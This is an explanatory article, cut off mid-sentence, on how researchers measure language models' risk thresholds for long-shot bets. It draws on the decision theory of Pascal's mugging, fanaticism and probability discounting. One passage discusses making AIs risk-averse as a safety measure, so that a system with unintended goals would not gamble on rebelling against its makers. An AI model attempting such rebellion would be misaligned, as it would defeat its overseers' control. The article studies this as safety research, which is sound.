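# Whether language models apply coherent stake and probability thresholds to long-shot bets

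## What is a long-shot bet, and what threshold does a model's choice imply?

A long-shot bet is a choice to pay a modest cost, or give up a modest sure gain, for a very small chance of a very large payoff. Buying a lottery ticket is an everyday example. Funding research that will probably fail but might cure a disease is another, though it has no published odds. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make or advise on risky choices for other people. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give negotiation, lending and household saving as examples. They point out that a person who hands over such decisions cannot say in advance what she would want in every case. When her instructions don't cover a case, the choice depends on the model's default attitude to risk.

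Suppose someone must choose between $10 for certain and a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $20 million and otherwise nothing. An option's *expected value* is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, so the ticket's expected value is 0.000001 × $20,000,000 = $20, twice the sure sum. A *risk-neutral* chooser values a gamble at its expected value and takes the ticket. A *risk-averse* chooser values the gamble at less than its expected value, and a *risk-seeking* chooser values it at more. The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. Someone who would swap the ticket for $6, but for no less, has a certainty equivalent of $6. The *risk premium* is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the expected value, which here is (6 − 20)/20, or −70%. A negative premium means the chooser is risk-averse.

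Turning the ticket down need not be a mistake. Twenty million dollars is two million times as much money as $10, but few people would find it two million times as good. Decision theorists account for this with a *utility function*, which *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A chooser who maximises expected utility averages these numbers, weighted by probability, whereas a risk-neutral chooser averages the dollars themselves. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root. Then $10 has a utility of 3.16 and $20 million has a utility of about 4,472, but a one-in-a-million chance of $20 million has an expected utility of only 0.0045, about 700 times smaller than that of the $10.

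Utility is only one possible reason for caution, and a cautious choice doesn't show which reason is behind it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) observe that a person who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a fortune may value certainty for its own sake, may have no use for a fortune, or both.

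### The two thresholds

Each way of valuing the ticket implies a point at which the chooser would change sides. The *probability threshold* is the lowest probability at which a chooser accepts a bet with a given payoff and cost. The *stake threshold* is the smallest payoff at which the chooser accepts a bet with a given probability and cost. In the example the cost is the $10 that the chooser gives up. A risk-neutral chooser wants the expected value to reach $10, so for a $20 million prize the probability must be at least 10/20,000,000, or one in two million. The square-root chooser is far harder to tempt:

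| Chooser | Certainty equivalent of the ticket | Probability threshold for a $20 million prize | Stake threshold at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $20 | 1 in 2 million | $10 million |
| Square-root utility | $0.00002 | about 1 in 1,400 | $10 trillion |

The same square-root chooser would value a coin flip for $20 at $5, half its expected value. That is marked but recognisable caution. At a one-in-a-million chance, though, this chooser would need a prize a million times as large as a risk-neutral chooser would. We can therefore infer little about long shots from coin-flip results unless we also know the rule that produced them. Plotting the probability threshold against the payoff gives a *threshold curve*, which may keep falling as the prize grows or may level off.

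A single answer only puts a bound on a threshold. A chooser who refuses the ticket has a certainty equivalent of $10 or less, a probability threshold above one in a million and a stake threshold above $20 million. A chooser who accepts might be risk-neutral, or might be somewhat risk-averse and value the ticket at $12.

### How a threshold comes out of repeated answers

A researcher infers a model's threshold by repeating the same choice, changing one number step by step, and looking for the point where the answers switch. Asking the model for its threshold could give a different result, because stated values and choices can disagree. The post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes this disagreement in 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An assistant with this pattern would recommend pursuing an 80% chance of a $300 job over a 20%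 chance of a $1,400 job, but in a separate session would put the higher selling price on the second. Both gambles have ordinary odds, and the disagreement may well look different for long shots.

Researchers need to ask a model the same question many times because its answer is partly random. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary (Foster, 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*). A setting called temperature concentrates that distribution on the most likely tokens or spreads it out. The same question can therefore get different answers, so researchers observe how often the model takes the ticket, say, in 30 of 50 tries.

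When a model must reply with a single letter, A or B, it computes an internal score for each, and the odds of A against B are exp((score of A − score of B)/temperature). Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of human choice, in which each option has a steady value plus a random shock and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Equal scores give each letter a probability of one half, so one half marks indifference, and the threshold is the point where the frequency of acceptance crosses one half. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they had to sample many answers and estimate the rest. A model that reasons before it answers draws many tokens before its final letter, so chance enters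 earlier, but one can still count how often it chooses each letter.

The stability tests of Mikaelson and colleagues show the whole procedure at even odds. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and must pick one of two options: an exact number of tokens (here an invented currency), or a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15, which makes eleven questions, and each question goes to the model 50 times. The researchers then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of sure choices,

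Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x))),

where x is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the x at which the curve passes one half, −b₀/b₁. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise works from how often models accept gambles, with payoffs between 20 and 200.

Two models can share a crossing point and still behave differently around it. One may always gamble up to a certain sure amount and never above it. Another may switch gradually, taking the sure option half the time at 60% of the gamble's expected value and most of the time at 70%. People usually switch gradually. Most of the frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested switch abruptly, though Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several of the tests. An abrupt switch makes behaviour easy to predict, but it shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between two of the sure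 amounts offered. In the token game, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.5, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, although the gamble is worth 10. The curve gives this estimate for a model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options are worth the same, so the half-token gap comes from the spacing of the questions and is not evidence of caution.

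Other models have no clear threshold at which they start gambling. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano, in one condition, gambled on 99.9% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and 0.2% of trials where it had the lower. GPT-4o mini gambled on 82.9% and 53.6%, so it took the gamble more often than not even when the gamble had the lower expected value. When the two options had equal expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled 27.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 31.6%, so both leaned towards the sure thing. These were again ordinary gambles, some with possible losses.

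A frequency of one half can also mislead. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so researchers swap the order and pool the results. In Foster's experiments, which used a two-player game instead of a lottery, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies when the payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either. Each action's pooled share was therefore exactly one half, even though the model's choice never varied within an ordering. A model with the same habit in a lottery test could have a pooled frequency of one half over a whole range of probabilities, and the "crossing point" would then be that whole range instead of a single value. Looking at each ordering separately reveals the problem.

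To find a model's probability threshold for the $20 million ticket, one would fix the two dollar amounts and lower the probability in steps. If the model took the ticket in 46 of 50 tries at one in 10,000 and in 9 of 50 at one in 100,000, its threshold would lie between those odds. Mikaelson and colleagues did not run such a test. All their gambles have even odds, and they leave very low probabilities of extreme payoffs to later work, though they call them a particular safety concern.

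### Pascal's mugging

A well-known long-shot bet in philosophy comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in full. The threat is almost certainly empty. But a few symbols can name the number, and formal versions of Occam's razor base a claim's probability on how briefly it can be stated, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Multiplying stakes by probability then favors paying. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI that followed the calculation, with no sense of the absurd to stop it, would let slight differences between tiny probabilities determine everything it did.

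*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the case as a dialogue with numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back many times as much. Pascal at first defends himself well, because he trusts the promise less as it grows. He sees perhaps a one in a thousand chance of getting 100 livres, and a much smaller chance of getting 20,000. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, whatever its size. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because that probability applies to every promise, the mugger can now raise the prize without making Pascal more doubtful. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at those odds are worth 100 days in expectation, for a net gain of 99. Pascal, who puts no upper limit on utility and rejects risk aversion,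 hands over the wallet.

*Fanaticism*, in the technical sense, means preferring a bet to any sure good if the payoff is large enough, however small the chance of winning. A fanatical chooser has a finite stake threshold at every probability above zero, while a chooser with a probability floor turns down any bet below that floor, whatever the prize. Writers on moral uncertainty use the word for a related fault, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes as oversensitivity to what an ethical theory says is at stake, combined with undersensitivity to how likely the theory is to be true.

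The mugger's argument does not require magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub wants a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. Refusing one mugger does not prove that a chooser has a probability floor, because the chooser may have found the prize too small or thought the promise even less likely than the mugger supposed. A lottery with printed odds rules out the second explanation, provided the chooser believes the odds.

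### Why thresholds matter

Anyone can exploit an agent that has no minimum probability for accepting a bet, simply by promising a larger payoff. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for the opposite disposition as a safety measure, with AI systems trained to prefer, for instance, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. If such a system turned out to have goals its makers never intended, it would tend to prefer a good chance of modest payment to a poor chance of successful rebellion. A rebellion with a small chance of an enormous payoff is itself a long-shot bet, so whether the system attempts it depends on its threshold.

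All of this assumes that the threshold measured in tests stays the same when the stakes change. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of someone who tries out a model on $1,000 of investments before trusting it with a whole retirement fund. If the model's attitude to risk changes with the sum, the trial was uninformative. The same problem arises in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, note that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles, while safety depends on how the system treats gambles with astronomically high stakes.

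Judging whether a model's thresholds are coherent involves two questions. The first is whether its choices satisfy *monotonicity*, the requirement that better odds or a larger payoff never make a bet less acceptable. A model that takes the $20 million ticket at one in a million but turns it down at one in 100,000 violates this requirement. Because choices are measured as frequencies, Buchanan and Foster require only that a model pick the better option more often than the worse one, so an occasional slip does not count against it.

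The other question is whether the thresholds are stable. They should stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes (*prompt stability*). One can also test whether the model's attitude to risk is the same for money, lives and computing power (*domain stability*). A model could pass the monotonicity test perfectly with dollars, and again with lives, yet require a one-in-a-thousand chance when the stakes are dollars and only a one-in-a-billion chance when they are lives. A chooser may have good reason for this difference, and Mikaelson and colleagues allow that different settings may call for different attitudes. But someone who had tested the model only with dollars could not have predicted its choices about lives.

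## What would a coherent set of thresholds look like?

Coherence depends on how one chooser's thresholds fit together, so two people can set very different thresholds for the same bet without either making a mistake. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of a gardener who wants to go for a walk but has heard that passing deer may eat the garden. If the garden is worth ten walks, the gardener should go only when the chance of deer is below 10%. If it is worth a hundred walks, the limit drops to 1%. Expected-utility theory lets the gardener place any value on the garden, as long as the gardener's other choices about deer and gardens are consistent with that value.

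### Monotone and transitive choices

If a chooser is monotone, better odds never make a bet less acceptable to it, so it has a single probability threshold for each prize. Without monotonicity, the chooser could alternate between accepting and refusing as the odds improve. Likewise, if a larger payoff never makes a bet less acceptable, the chooser has a single stake threshold at each probability.

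Monotonicity in payoff also means that the threshold curve never rises as the prize grows, provided the chooser regards the larger prize as at least as good. Suppose a chooser's threshold were 0.02% for a prize of $1 million and 0.05% for a prize of $1 billion. At a probability of 0.03%, this chooser would take the bet for $1 million and refuse it for $1 billion. The curve can be flat, since a larger prize need not make a bet more attractive.

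Both kinds of monotonicity are special cases of *stochastic dominance*. One ticket stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of winning at least any given sum, and a better chance for some sum. The dominance principle is that the dominant ticket is always better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that anyone who denies this principle must accept one of two odd claims, either that replacing an outcome with a better one can fail to improve a ticket, or that a ticket's value depends on something besides its outcomes and their probabilities. The principle is weak enough to allow risk aversion.

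The remaining condition is transitivity. A chooser who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. Imagine someone who prefers a 1% chance of $5,000 to a sure $10, and a 0.01% chance of $5 million to the 1% chance, but prefers the sure $10 to the 0.01% chance. If this person will pay a cent for each preferred swap, three swaps return them to the original $10, three cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. A threshold curve cannot reveal this fault because every point on it compares a bet with a sure sum, so a test for it has to include choices between bets.

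### The threshold curves of four rules

An expected-utility chooser weighs the utility of the sure sum against the utility of the prize multiplied by its probability. Set the utility of nothing at zero, and write c for the sure sum and S for the prize. The chooser accepts when p × u(S) is at least u(c), so the probability threshold is

p* = u(c) / u(S).

For an agent that maximizes expected value, u(x) = x and the threshold is c/S, the stake divided by the prize. If the stake is $10 and the prize is $1,000, the threshold is 1%. Multiplying the prize by 1,000 divides the threshold by 1,000.

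Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts. For someone who already has $10,000, winning x dollars adds ln(1 + x/10,000) to utility. A sure $10 adds 0.0009995, and a prize of $1 million adds ln(101), or 4.615. Dividing the first number by the second gives a threshold of 0.022%, the chance of winning the $1 million above which the bet is better than the sure $10.

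*Constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA) uses the function u(x) = −exp(−ax), which researchers have also used as a target for training models. Under this function, a chooser's attitude to a gamble does not depend on wealth. Adding 1 gives u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), which leaves every choice unchanged and sets the utility of $0 at zero. No prize can then have a utility above 1. With a = 0.01 per dollar, $10 has a utility of 0.0952 and $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995, so a billion dollars is worth hardly more than $1,000.

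The fourth rule is *small-probability discounting*, which treats probabilities below a fixed cutoff as zero and otherwise follows expected value. Its threshold is the larger of c/S and the cutoff. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000.

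The table gives the lowest probability at which each chooser will give up a sure $10.

| Rule | Prize $1,000 | Prize $1 million | Prize $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $10,000 | 1.05% | 0.022% | 0.0087% |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

No row rises from left to right, so all four choosers pass the monotonicity test. A model that passes could be following any of these rules or another one, even though the rules' thresholds for the billion-dollar prize range from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million.

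At ordinary odds and small stakes, the same four choosers behave almost identically. For a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing, the expected-value chooser and the discounter both have a certainty equivalent of $10, the logarithmic chooser's is half a cent lower, and the CARA chooser's is $9.50. If a token counts as a dollar, the CARA chooser would switch between 9 and 10 tokens, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the token game of Mikaelson and colleagues. A reader couldn't tell from that result alone whether the model would take a 1% chance of a billion dollars.

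### Where the floors come from

Two of the rules, CARA and discounting, have a probability floor. For a bounded utility function the floor follows from the threshold formula. As the prize grows, u(S) approaches its ceiling, so the threshold approaches

floor = u(cost) / ceiling.

With CARA the ceiling is 1 and the floor for a $10 cost is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. The cost appears in the numerator, so a cheaper bet has a lower floor. A discounting floor is simply the cutoff, whatever the bet costs. Changing the cost while keeping the prize at $1 billion brings out the difference:

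| Rule | Cost $1 | Cost $10 | Cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 0.00001% |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $10,000 | 0.00087% | 0.0087% | 0.086% |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When a bet costs $10, the logarithmic chooser and the discounter have almost the same probability threshold. When it costs $1, the logarithmic chooser's threshold falls to about 1 in 115,000, while the discounter's stays at 1 in 10,000. Varying the cost can therefore help show which rule a model's refusals follow.

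Under logarithmic utility, the probability threshold keeps falling toward zero as the prize grows, although its curve appears to level off. The threshold is 0.0087% for a $1 billion prize, and halving it would take a prize 100,000 times larger, or $100 trillion. At odds of one in a million, a chooser with $10,000 would give up $10 only for a prize of about 10^438 dollars. This chooser is fanatical in the technical sense, since some finite prize is always enough, but would turn down any bet at those odds that anyone could fund.

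The thresholds also depend on wealth. A logarithmic chooser with $1 million would give up $10 for a 1-in-690,000 chance of $1 billion, while one with $10,000 would need at least a 1-in-11,500 chance. A model that isn't told whose money is at stake has to assume some level of wealth, and different assumptions would produce different but equally coherent curves.

### Money, lives and other goods

A ceiling on utility is easiest to defend for money. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér argued that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, because ten million already satisfy any reasonable desire. A ceiling is harder to defend for saving lives, since the second million people have as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people improves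 the world n times as much as helping one. Utility then has no ceiling as the number of people helped grows.

A chooser's thresholds can coherently differ between goods, because their utility can be bounded for money and unbounded for lives. Such a person might refuse to pay $10 for a 5% chance of a billion dollars, yet give up the certainty of saving one life for a slightly better than one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion.

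A coherent chooser's thresholds in different domains are still linked wherever the chooser compares prizes across those domains. If a chooser regards two prizes as equally good, say a sum of money and the rescue of a certain number of people, then by the same principle of dominance, a 1-in-1,000 chance of either must be equally good. If the chooser has to give up the same thing for either bet, the two prizes must have the same probability threshold. Testing this requires asking the chooser to compare the prizes directly, as well as asking about the bets.

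A pure discounting rule depends only on probability, so it must apply the same cutoff to every kind of good. A chooser who ignores a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fortune because it is too improbable must also ignore a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving a million people. One could set a separate cutoff for each kind of good, but then the choice would no longer depend on probability alone, and it would be unclear which cutoff applied to an outcome that both made money and saved lives. If a model's cutoff for money differs from its cutoff for lives, a single discounting rule cannot explain both.

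### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Each rule so far has an awkward feature. Expected value sets no minimum probability, and under CARA an agent would keep $10 rather than take a 9% chance of any fortune. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every rule has some problem of this kind. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good trade, but the person dies that night after making 50,000 of them, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

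The argument behind the story has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For any payoff and any probability, some larger payoff makes up for a slight drop in the probability.
2. Betterness is transitive.
3. Therefore, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the sure payoff.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it denies that a slight drop in probability is always worth accepting for some larger prize. They call it *reckless* if it accepts that any probability above zero of a large enough prize is better than a smaller prize for certain, which is nearly the same as what Wilkinson and others call fanaticism. If a theory isn't timid, a finite number of slight drops, each worth accepting, leads from certainty to any probability above zero. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better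 than the first, so the theory is reckless. Anyone who wants to be neither timid nor reckless has to give up transitivity.

The choice of numbers doesn't matter. Start with a sure $10 and let each step multiply the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.99. Each step makes the expected value 9.9 times larger. After 69 steps the chance of winning anything is just under one half, and after 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000, for a prize of 10^1,001 dollars. The four choosers get off at different points:

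| Rule | Last step accepted | Chance of winning at that point | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | all 1,000 | 0.004% | reckless |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth $10,000 | 102nd | 36% | reckless |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 2nd | 98% | timid |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | 916th | 0.01% | timid |

The CARA chooser prefers a 98% chance of $1,000 to a 97% chance of $10,000, and no larger prize would change that. The discounter accepts 916 trades, then refuses a very similar one because it would lower the probability from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below. The logarithmic chooser also stops, but only because a tenfold increase in the prize is no longer enough. A hundredfold increase would be enough for the next step, and for each later step some multiple would be enough, so this chooser accepts the first premise and is committed to the conclusion.

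Timidity has drawbacks beyond the refused bargain. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. If a win instead saved 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise, the raffle would seem far better, since a win would almost always save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer. This change can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds, the smaller number is zero, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. A timid theory might rank this below the original raffle, but only by rejecting at least one of the improvements.

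A further objection to timid theories concerns people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose one act creates n good lives with probability p + q, and another creates n + N good lives with probability p. A timid theory will sometimes fail to prefer the second act, even when N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. But the n lives that have probability p under both acts might be in another galaxy, beyond anyone's influence. If we set them aside, the choice is between a minute chance of n lives and a far larger chance of N lives, which looks easy. The timid ranking thus depends on possible lives that the chooser can't affect. This objection is much more serious in choices about lives than in a household's decision about a lottery ticket. It has little force there because the value of more money properly depends on the wealth the household already has, however it arose.

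A ceiling on value can even lead a chooser to favor some long shots. The paper's earlier version, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), describes a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and helping everyone now alive adds almost nothing, but if it was terrible, helping even a few people adds a noticeable amount. A chooser with bounded value might therefore prefer an act that helps a few people only if the past was terrible over an act that helps everyone if it was good.

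Reckless theories have trouble with gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the game is better than any of its prizes, which are all finite. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this conflicts with the plausible principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. By that principle, the St. Petersburg game would be better than itself. They show that every reckless theory allows a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes, whether or not the theory uses expected utility.

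Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. However good a sure thing is, a reckless chooser prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff. An infinite payoff is better still, so this chooser prefers any chance of one to any finite good. Someone could talk a reckless chooser out of a particular bet on a finite prize by showing that the odds are worse than they seemed, but if the prize were infinite, they would have to prove that the chance is zero.

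### Objections to discounting

Discounting, or treating very small probabilities as zero, appeals to people who want to refuse Pascal's mugger without putting a limit on how much good there can be. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and philosophers now call it *Nicolausian discounting*. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* by arguing that people who maximise expected utility in the St. Petersburg game or when facing Pascal's mugger will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death.

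Monton's supporting argument, which Wilkinson labels "YOLO" (you only live once), is that nobody lives long enough for long shots to average out. A person who took a one-in-a-million bet every day for 80 years would have about a 3% chance of ever winning. This answers a common defence of expected value, that maximising it is a good policy in the long run because the average winnings from a bet repeated often enough almost certainly come close to the expected value.

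Wilkinson accepts that the argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but finds it weaker in morality, where the results of countless people's decisions add up. If ten million people each take an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing enormous good, about ten will succeed. Similarly, if a language model advises millions of users to take long-shot bets, somebody will probably win. But each user can make only so many bets in a lifetime, and a user who loses gains nothing from a stranger's success. How much force the argument has for a model's advice therefore depends on whether the advice is meant to benefit each user or to increase the total benefit across users. Repetition doesn't help if all the users' bets depend on the same event.

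The cutoff is hard to justify. Buffon based his figure on a risk that a man of 56 happens to ignore, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's actual habits do not show what they ought to do. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists arbitrariness among the main objections to discounting small probabilities, although it grants that the practice gives intuitive verdicts and keeps the mathematics simple. Any cutoff also leaves long shots just above it. Beckstead and Thomas observe that someone who ignores probabilities below 0.00001, and whose values are unbounded, will still give up any sure good for a large enough prize at a probability of 0.000011. They allow that a vague cutoff might lessen the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

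The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a principled reason for a cutoff. Every decision theory lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and no practical rule can require infinite precision, so people may also ignore probabilities within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin, so if people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith's cutoff can vary between lotteries, which avoids having to dismiss half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers. But because it can always be set below the probability of the least likely outcome, it provides no fixed minimum, and Wilkinson notes that it is compatible with fanaticism.

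The effect of a probability cutoff also depends on how the outcomes are divided. A discounter with Buffon's cutoff would take seriously a ticket with a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning a car. But if the car is equally likely to be red, blue or green, each colour has a chance of 1 in 15,000, and a discounter who counts each colour as a different outcome would treat the ticket as worthless. In the extreme case of a shuffled deck of cards, every possible order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them is certain to come up.

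The same difficulty arises over time. *On expected utility, part 2* points out that a small probability can be broken into a series of larger ones. Suppose a discounter will always swap a sure sum for a coin flip that pays three times as much. Starting with $10, they would accept fourteen flips in a row if they kept winning, and would end up with about $48 million. But they would refuse a single ticket with the same 1-in-16,384 chance of $48 million. The discounter therefore plans to stop before the last flip, but wants to continue once they reach it, and would pay to change the plan in either direction. Repeated risks pose a related puzzle. The chance of dying on a single car journey may be negligible, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk large enough to matter.

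The third problem concerns dominance. A discounter has no reason to prefer the better of two chances when both fall below the cutoff. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that such a chooser is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. Monton uses dominance to break ties, so that a free ticket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fortune beats no ticket. This helps only when one option dominates the other. For example, one ticket might pay $1 billion if any of the first nine balls is drawn from an urn of 100,000, and another might pay $1 billion and one dollar if the tenth is drawn. The first ticket is nine times as likely to win, but neither dominates, because only the second offers a chance of the extra dollar. A discounter with Buffon's cutoff treats both tickets as worth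 nothing and still has no reason to prefer the first.

Beckstead and Thomas use *tail discounting* to repair some of these faults. For each outcome, the chooser asks how likely it is to get that outcome or a better one, and how likely it is to get that outcome or a worse one, rather than how likely that exact outcome is. If either probability is below the cutoff, the outcome counts as extreme. The chooser then compares options by their expected value given that nothing extreme happens, and uses the extreme outcomes only to break ties. The colour of the car no longer matters, since the chance of a prize at least as good as a car is 1 in 5,000 whatever its colour. Tail discounting also gives the right answer in the urn case.

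The cutoff remains, though, so saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it ranks under saving one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including tail discounting, leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that one of these problems returns even if the cutoff varies with the context. These results count against discounting as a complete theory of rational choice. But a simple cutoff can still pass Buffon's kind of test, with one prize, stated odds and a sure alternative, because its threshold curve there is monotone.

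### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson instead defends the reckless conclusion, at least for moral decisions. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds speculative physics that has a minute chance of letting blissful lives continue forever in the distant future. Even if that chance were 1 in 10^100, expected value would favour the physics. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but argues that the alternatives are worse and that one can reach fanaticism without assuming expected value.

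Part of his case is that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people wrongly treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a far smaller chance counts for nothing is weak evidence that it should be ignored. But while these errors show that people respond badly to probabilities in general, they give no particular reason to think that a 1 in 10^100 chance deserves enough weight to justify letting someone die.

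Wilkinson's first positive argument is a chain of bets like the devil's, with lives saved as the prize. It assumes that there is some slight proportional drop in probability that a large enough increase in value always compensates for, a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs. He concedes that a sceptic can reject it, for instance by adopting a bounded utility function, and that doing so may seem less strange than fanaticism.

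Wilkinson puts more weight on what else someone who rejects fanaticism must accept. One of his arguments is that such a person must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, as a discounter is near the cutoff, or rank pairs of lotteries differently when only the scale of their payoffs changes. The CARA chooser does the second, taking a sure $10 over a 5% chance of $1,000 but a 5% chance of $10 over a sure ten cents. This seems harmless for money, because a thousand dollars need not be a hundred times as good as ten. But Wilkinson's payoffs are amounts of moral value itself, so that explanation is not available and the argument is harder to answer.

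His last two arguments extend the objection about distant galaxies. Without fanaticism, he argues, the ranking of two acts today can depend on how much good or bad there was in ancient Egypt, which neither act affects. The sceptic may also have to decline to rank two options now, despite knowing that they would reach the same ranking whatever else they learned about the distant past. A defender of bounded value can accept the dependence on Egypt as a consequence of the ceiling, but it is a strange consequence for someone who thinks that the value of saving a life comes from the life.

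Beckstead and Thomas give the main reply on the other side, that a fanatical theory inherits the trouble with the St. Petersburg game and the obsession with infinite payoffs. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* reports a middle position from Christian Tarsney, who argues against the view that one must refuse extreme long shots but does not conclude that one must accept them. On this *permissivist* view, preferences may be incomplete, so that neither the sure good nor the long shot is better and the chooser may take either. A permissivist's threshold would be a range of probabilities instead of a single point. Inside that range, someone could accept a bet one day and refuse it at slightly better odds the next, and each choice would be permissible taken alone. Monotonicity would then apply only to the edges of the range, which are the odds at which the chooser must accept and the odds, if any,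 at which the chooser must refuse.

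## How is a model's threshold measured, and does the method change the answer?

Economists call a step-by-step series of choices like the one in the token game a *price list*. They devised it for people, who sometimes see the whole list at once and say at which row they would switch options. Mikaelson and colleagues offer the model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They normally show it one row at a time, with no hint that other rows exist. A full list would reveal the range of sure amounts, and a chooser with no firm preference might switch near the middle. The middle is 10 tokens, which is also the gamble's expected value, so such a chooser would look risk-neutral.

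The prompt asks the model to judge which option is better for itself and reply with A or B. The researchers put the sure amount first in some prompts and the gamble first in others. One version of the prompt yields 550 answers, and they fit the S-shaped curve described earlier to those answers.

### Gradual switches, step size and ties

The fitted curve has a position and a steepness. Its position gives the certainty equivalent. Its steepness gives the distance over which the share of sure choices climbs from 25% to 75%, which is

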